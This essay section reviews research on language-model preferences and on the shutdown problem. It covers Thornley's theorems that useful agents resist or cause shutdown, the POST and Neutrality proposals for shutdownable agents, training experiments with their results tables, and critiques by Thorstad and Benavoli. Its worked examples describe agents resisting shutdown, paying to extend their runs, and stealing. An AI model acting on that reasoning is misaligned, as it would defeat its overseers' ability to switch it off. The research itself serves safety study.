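A reward model ranks every pair of answers, but a language model trained with one doesn't necessarily have complete preferences of its own. Some researchers have tried to measure those preferences. Others want to give agents deliberate gaps in their preferences, hoping that such agents won't resist being turned off. Both groups mostly use "preference" for a pattern of answers or actions, so their results don't depend on whether AI systems want things as people do.

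### Measuring preferences with forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models about 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Each question described two outcomes, asked which the model would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions with the outcomes in both orders and recorded how often a model picked each one. (500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so they asked only about the pairs likely to be most informative.)

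They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, the utility of x varies from one question to the next around a mean μ(x), with variance σ²(x), and:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Mazeika and colleagues scored completeness by the average confidence of a model's choices. A model that picked one outcome 95 per cent of the time scored higher than one that picked it 55 per cent of the time. Larger models were more decisive, and more consistent when the wording of a comparison changed. The researchers interpret this as emerging completeness, but add that confidence alone doesn't show whether the preferences are coherent or "merely random arrangements".

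A test of transitivity sampled sets of three outcomes and estimated how often a model's preferences formed a cycle, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. For the largest models this happened less than 1 per cent of the time. Random choices would form a cycle a quarter of the time, so the large models' answers clearly follow some order.

Their decisiveness is much weaker evidence of completeness. Completeness allows ties, so a model that was exactly indifferent between many outcomes would have complete preferences but a low decisiveness score. A model with gaps in its preferences can also score high. If the person with weights from 0.4 to 0.6 on interest always picks the more secure career when they can't rank two, they will choose exactly as if their weight were 0.4. Their choices will be perfectly decisive and never form a cycle, so no series of forced choices will reveal the gap.

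### What a sweetening test would add

Forced choices can still reveal gaps that a model resolves unpredictably. If a model chooses a parrot over a piano about half the time, an experimenter could add a free cage to the parrot and check whether the model still chooses each option about half the time.

The experimenter would also need to check that the model nearly always prefers the parrot with a cage to the parrot without one. This matters more for language models than for people, because a model may favour an answer because of its position. If a model always answered "A", averaging over both orders would make it appear to split evenly on every pair, whether or not the parrot came with a cage.

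Mazeika and colleagues' utility model treats split answers as variation around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) question this approach in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They repeatedly asked seven models about the same pairs across four tasks, then fitted a mixture of several Bradley–Terry rankings plus some noise. The mixture often explained the models' inconsistencies better than a single utility did.

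A mixture of rankings can also explain the annotators' choices among A, A⁺ and B in the previous section, which no single set of scores fitted. Half the answers could come from a ranking with B first and half from one with B last. In a case study on the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, Chawla and colleagues also found that models with different overall rankings could share some of the rankings in their mixtures.

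This evidence against a single utility function is stronger than the evidence for one from Mazeika and colleagues' confidence scores. But it doesn't show that the model's preferences have gaps, because the model could have a complete ranking each time it answers and switch rankings as the context changes. A set of rankings produces a gap only if the system prefers one option to another when all the rankings agree and has no preference when they disagree.

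Adding "can't decide" to the possible answers may not help much either. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a list of someone's preferences and asked how that person would rank bundles of items. For example, if someone ranks four items w, x, y, z from best to worst, the list doesn't settle whether they prefer w and z together to x and y together. Two models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", to questions the list left open, even when the researchers rewrote the list in ordinary language. They correctly answered every matched question that the list did settle. The experiment concerned someone else's preferences, but a model that rarely recognizes gaps in a list is unlikely to reliably report gaps in its own preferences.

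### Why a complete ranking makes shutdown difficult

Thornley, who argued against coherence theorems, wants to use gaps in the design of agents. The aim is an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems that suggest this will be hard. Roughly:

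- An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and an agent that prefers the opposite will try to cause it.
- An agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
- An agent patient enough to be useful will pay costs now to affect whether someone presses the button later. The more patient it is, the more it will pay.

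The first theorem is the simplest. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press its shutdown button, and that it could cut this to 20 per cent without changing anything else. If it prefers what happens when it keeps running, interfering makes that outcome more likely.

The second theorem assumes completeness, so an agent can lack a preference between a short run and a long one only if it ranks them as equal. Designers would have to keep the two exactly equal in every situation.

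Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to another assumption behind the first theorem, that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about whether it has interfered. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something horrible he finds on a walk, but drops it when asked. An agent might similarly prefer to keep running unless someone asks it to stop. The request could lead the agent to expect bad results from continuing, or the agent could simply care about doing what people ask.

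Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't show that such an agent would ignore a request. But Thornley's proposal is for agents whose training has gone wrong, which may not care about requests as their designers intended. A safeguard that doesn't depend on good goals would be useful for them.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley proposes giving up completeness, which the second theorem assumes. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) calls a possible "life" of an agent, from start to shutdown, a trajectory. Thornley proposes that an agent should have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. He calls this condition POST, for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". For example, an agent that wants paperclips would prefer making five in two steps to making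 four in two steps, but would have no preference between making five in two steps and making 500 in ten.

Indifference between all trajectories of different lengths wouldn't work. Suppose the agent were indifferent between making five paperclips in two steps and some ten-step trajectory, and also between that trajectory and making four paperclips in two steps. By transitivity, it would be indifferent between making five and making four in two steps, and by the same argument it would have no preferences at all. With gaps, the agent can be neutral about length and still care how many paperclips it makes.

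Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

These gaps are also much larger than the ones people seem to have. A big enough raise will settle a person's choice between law and music, but no number of paperclips would make this agent prefer the longer run. Thornley sees no reason why gaps should have a maximum size. That seems fair for a designed agent, since nobody has to find its preferences reasonable.

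### From gaps to leaving the button alone

Outside simple test environments, an agent chooses between lotteries over trajectories rather than between the trajectories themselves. Any competent agent will give every trajectory length some chance of occurring, whatever it chooses. POST doesn't cover choices between such lotteries, so Thornley has to add other conditions.

1. Three further principles extend the gaps from trajectories to lotteries, so that the agent has preferences only between lotteries that give some chance to all the same lengths. One of them is Negative Dominance, which Lederman showed to be in conflict with independence when preferences have gaps.
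2. If the agent lacks a preference between several results, it prefers not to pay to shift probability among them. Thornley compares this to a free ice cream whose flavour depends on a spin of a wheel. If you have no preference between the flavours, you won't pay a dollar to bias the wheel.
3. It follows that the agent never pays to shift probability between lengths. Thornley calls this Neutrality.
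4. Resisting shutdown nearly always uses some time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals. If the agent also never chooses an option when it prefers an available alternative, it won't resist whenever resisting has such a cost.

For example, suppose that resisting costs an agent one paperclip but makes a longer run much more likely:

| | Chance of a short run | Paperclips if short | Paperclips if long | Expected paperclips |
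|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the two options at each length and allows shutdown, because doing so gives one more paperclip either way.

Gaps alone would not give this result. If the agent's preferences fitted the multi-utility theorem, some of its utility functions would rank every long run above every short one, and others would do the opposite. Resisting shutdown would score higher on the first kind, and allowing it would score higher on the second. The agent would therefore have a gap between the two options, and if it chose at random whenever it had a gap, it would sometimes resist. The result thus depends mainly on the second step in Thornley's argument, which requires giving up independence, an assumption of the multi-utility theorem.

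Thornley gives a case in which neutral agents violate independence. Option X leads to a short run with 1 paperclip (probability 0.8) or a long run with 6. Option Y leads to a short run with 1 paperclip (probability 0.2) or a long run with 5. A neutral agent prefers X. Now suppose a coin toss will decide whether the agent gets its chosen option or Z, a long run with only 1 paperclip:

| | Average if short | Average if long |
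|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 6 |
| Y | 1 | 5 |
| Even chance of X or Z | 1 | 1.83 |
| Even chance of Y or Z | 1 | 2.78 |

The agent now prefers the mixture with Y, because Y leads to more long runs and so raises their average more. Before the toss it would want to commit to Y, although after the toss it would prefer X. Choosing Y means giving up a paperclip to make a long run likelier. Thornley accepts that this is a drawback but expects that agents would have to give up enough to make such commitments that they will rarely do so. Designers could also try to increase the amount agents must give up.

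### Making a neutral agent useful

Neutrality does not settle most investment decisions. Suppose an agent can earn a user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if the agent is still running. The first option is better if the run is short and the second is better if it is long, so a neutral agent needs another rule to choose between them.

Thornley derives one called Neutrality+. Write u_l(X) for the agent's expected utility from X, given that its run has length l. If two lotteries give some chance to the same finite set of lengths, the agent chooses X over Y whenever:

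Σ u_l(X) > Σ u_l(Y)

The sums leave out the probability of each length. In the example, taking the money now is worth 1 if the run is short and 1 if it is long, for a total of 2. Investing is worth 0 and 3, for a total of 3, so the agent invests. Adding utilities across lengths requires a common unit, which trainers can set by making the agent indifferent between suitable pairs of lotteries. The derivation also assumes transitivity, a weakened form of independence, and all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for lotteries of any one length.

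Training gives the agent gaps in its preferences between trajectories of different lengths, but it still has a complete ranking of the options it faces in use. That ranking ignores how likely each length is, so the agent acts roughly as you might if you were certain that nothing you did could change your chance of dying at any moment.

Such an agent could be reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, working earns a user $1 and carries a 1 per cent chance of early shutdown, while stealing earns $2 and carries a 99 per cent chance. If the agent isn't shut down early, it earns another $100 whichever it chose. Working has an expected value of $100 and stealing has an expected value of $3, but the agent steals because stealing earns a dollar more both with and without early shutdown. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about theft. This is somewhat reassuring,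 provided the damage is small enough to repair.

Neutrality+ can also favour resisting shutdown. Suppose that surviving after trying to resist would be evidence that the agent was powerful, so it would then expect 10 paperclips instead of 2. The sum for resisting is 0 + 10, which is more than the 1 + 3 for allowing shutdown. Thornley thinks such cases will rarely matter, partly because an agent that doesn't care about its chance of survival would put as little effort as possible into resisting.

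### Training agents to choose lengths at random

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to train simple agents to satisfy POST in a single gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and many boards. Its agents collected coins of different values before shutdown and could step on a button that delayed shutdown.

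The agent plays the same board several times without remembering earlier runs. On run i, the reward for a coin worth c is:

r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the greatest total value it could collect in a run of that length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, and Cullen and colleagues set it to 0.9.

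Suppose there are two lengths, the best coin is worth 2 in a short run and 4 in a long one, and the agent chose the long run on its first two attempts. On the third attempt, the best coin in a long run earns 0.9¹ × 4/4 = 0.9, and the best coin in a short run earns 0.9⁻¹ × 2/2 = 1.11. Dividing by m removes the advantage of the more valuable coin, and the power of λ raises the reward for the length chosen less often. The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and then collect as much as possible.

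Cullen and colleagues score agents on usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the average share of the available coin value that an agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality measures how random the agent's choice of length is, using the entropy of the choice probabilities. With two lengths, neutrality runs from 0, when the agent always chooses the same one, to 1, when it chooses each half the time.

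They trained agents on 976 boards, counting rotated and reflected versions, and tested them on 200 with new designs. A later version of the paper, *Towards shutdownable agents*, adds two language models with about 8 billion parameters each. They trained on 2,048 prompts, each offering a better and a worse option at each of two lengths, and faced 500 prompts about new kinds of task in the test:

| System | Usefulness | Neutrality |
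|---|---|---|
| Gridworld agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Gridworld agents trained with A2C, another standard algorithm | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before training | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after training | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gridworld agents were 11 per cent (PPO) and 18 per cent (A2C) more useful on the test boards than agents trained with ordinary rewards, perhaps because random choices kept them from overfitting. Their neutrality scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent that chose one of two lengths 79 per cent of the time on every board would still score about 0.74.

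The language models' near-even splits could also be a habit of dividing choices between the best short option and the best long one. Under POST, a model should still split evenly if it had to choose between only the *worst* short option and the best long one. Prompts that always offer all four options don't include this choice, which would repeat the sweetening test.

A further test asked whether the training also produced Neutrality. In 500 new prompts, the language models could pay to make a longer run more likely. Paying raised the expected score but lowered the score at each length:

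| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts on which paying was the likeliest answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

This is encouraging because the training prompts had no lotteries in them. But Neutrality requires a probability of zero, and 0.23 is well above that. Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown when doing so carried no penalty or raised its score at each length, so it had partly learned a general aversion to delaying. Qwen mostly avoided this mistake. Both models are also small by current standards, and they answered multiple-choice questions rather than carrying out long tasks.

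### Whether the gaps would last

One worry is that an agent would fill the gaps in its preferences to protect itself from money pumps. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid them by making a plan and keeping to it, as in the earlier debate about exploitation.

Further training may be a greater danger. Thornley notes that in the standard reinforcement learning setting, where an agent always knows what state it is in, at least one optimal policy never chooses at random. An agent that learned such a policy would have complete preferences by the behavioural definition. If a developer trained an agent to choose run lengths at random, later training on ordinary tasks in which longer runs earned more reward could undo this.

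Reflection might do the same. Wentworth and Lorell argued that an agent that planned far ahead under risk would be under pressure to act on a single ranking. Thornley's agents already have one for the choices they face, so the result depends on how they fill in their gaps. If they adopt Neutrality+, their ranking ignores the chance of shutdown, but if they settle on how much of a short run to trade for a long one, they care about length again and the first theorem applies.

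Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that training an agent to satisfy POST reliably may be as hard as giving it good goals. They expect it to be easier, because the condition is simple and trainers can directly observe how long a run lasts. They plan to test this by comparing how well POST and other conditions carry over to new situations.

Thorstad mainly objects that training an agent to be neutral makes it perform worse. On a board where a longer run gives access to more coins, the neutral agent still takes the short run half the time, however many coins it gives up. The usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss because it compares each run only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues accept that total coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of "useful", but an agent that maximized them would have to prefer longer runs. Thornley's case of the thief shows that the loss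 remains even when the agent doesn't directly choose the length of its run. The loss seems acceptable only if designers have serious doubts about the agent's goals.

### Giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority

Benavoli and colleagues drop completeness for human preferences in the assistance game, but for shutdown they drop a different axiom. They start with an agent whose utility is the sum of a value for its task and a value for obeying a shutdown instruction. If obeying is worth 100, the agent will disobey whenever disobeying gains it more than 100 on the task. Raising the value of obeying only raises this threshold.

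They therefore give the instruction absolute, or "lexical", priority. When a person says "shut down", any option that obeys ranks above any option that doesn't, regardless of the effect on the task. The agent compares two options by their value for the task only when both obey or neither does. The priority also has to depend on what the person says, since an agent that always valued shutting down would be useless.

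Such an agent can have a complete ranking, but the ranking violates continuity, like that of the person who used security only to break ties between careers. No finite utility can represent this priority, so Benavoli and colleagues use an ordered list of utilities and compare each one only when all the earlier ones tie.

| | Thornley | Benavoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom dropped for the agent | Completeness, and then independence | Continuity |
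| Attitude to shutdown | Ignores how likely it is | Obeys an instruction before anything else |
| What training must convey | No preference between runs of different lengths | What counts as an instruction and as obeying it |

Absolute priority is easier to explain and doesn't make an agent careless about being shut down when it could be doing useful work. But Benavoli and colleagues admit that a preference that depends on the instruction is hard to learn from data about people's choices, while Thornley's trainers need only count the steps in each run.

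Absolute priority also has strange effects under risk. If an agent could raise its chance of obeying from 99.99 to 99.991 per cent, a strict priority would require it to do so, however much worse it then performed the task. Designers could avoid this by applying the priority only to options the agent knows would be disobedient, but they would then have to decide how likely disobedience must be before an option counts.
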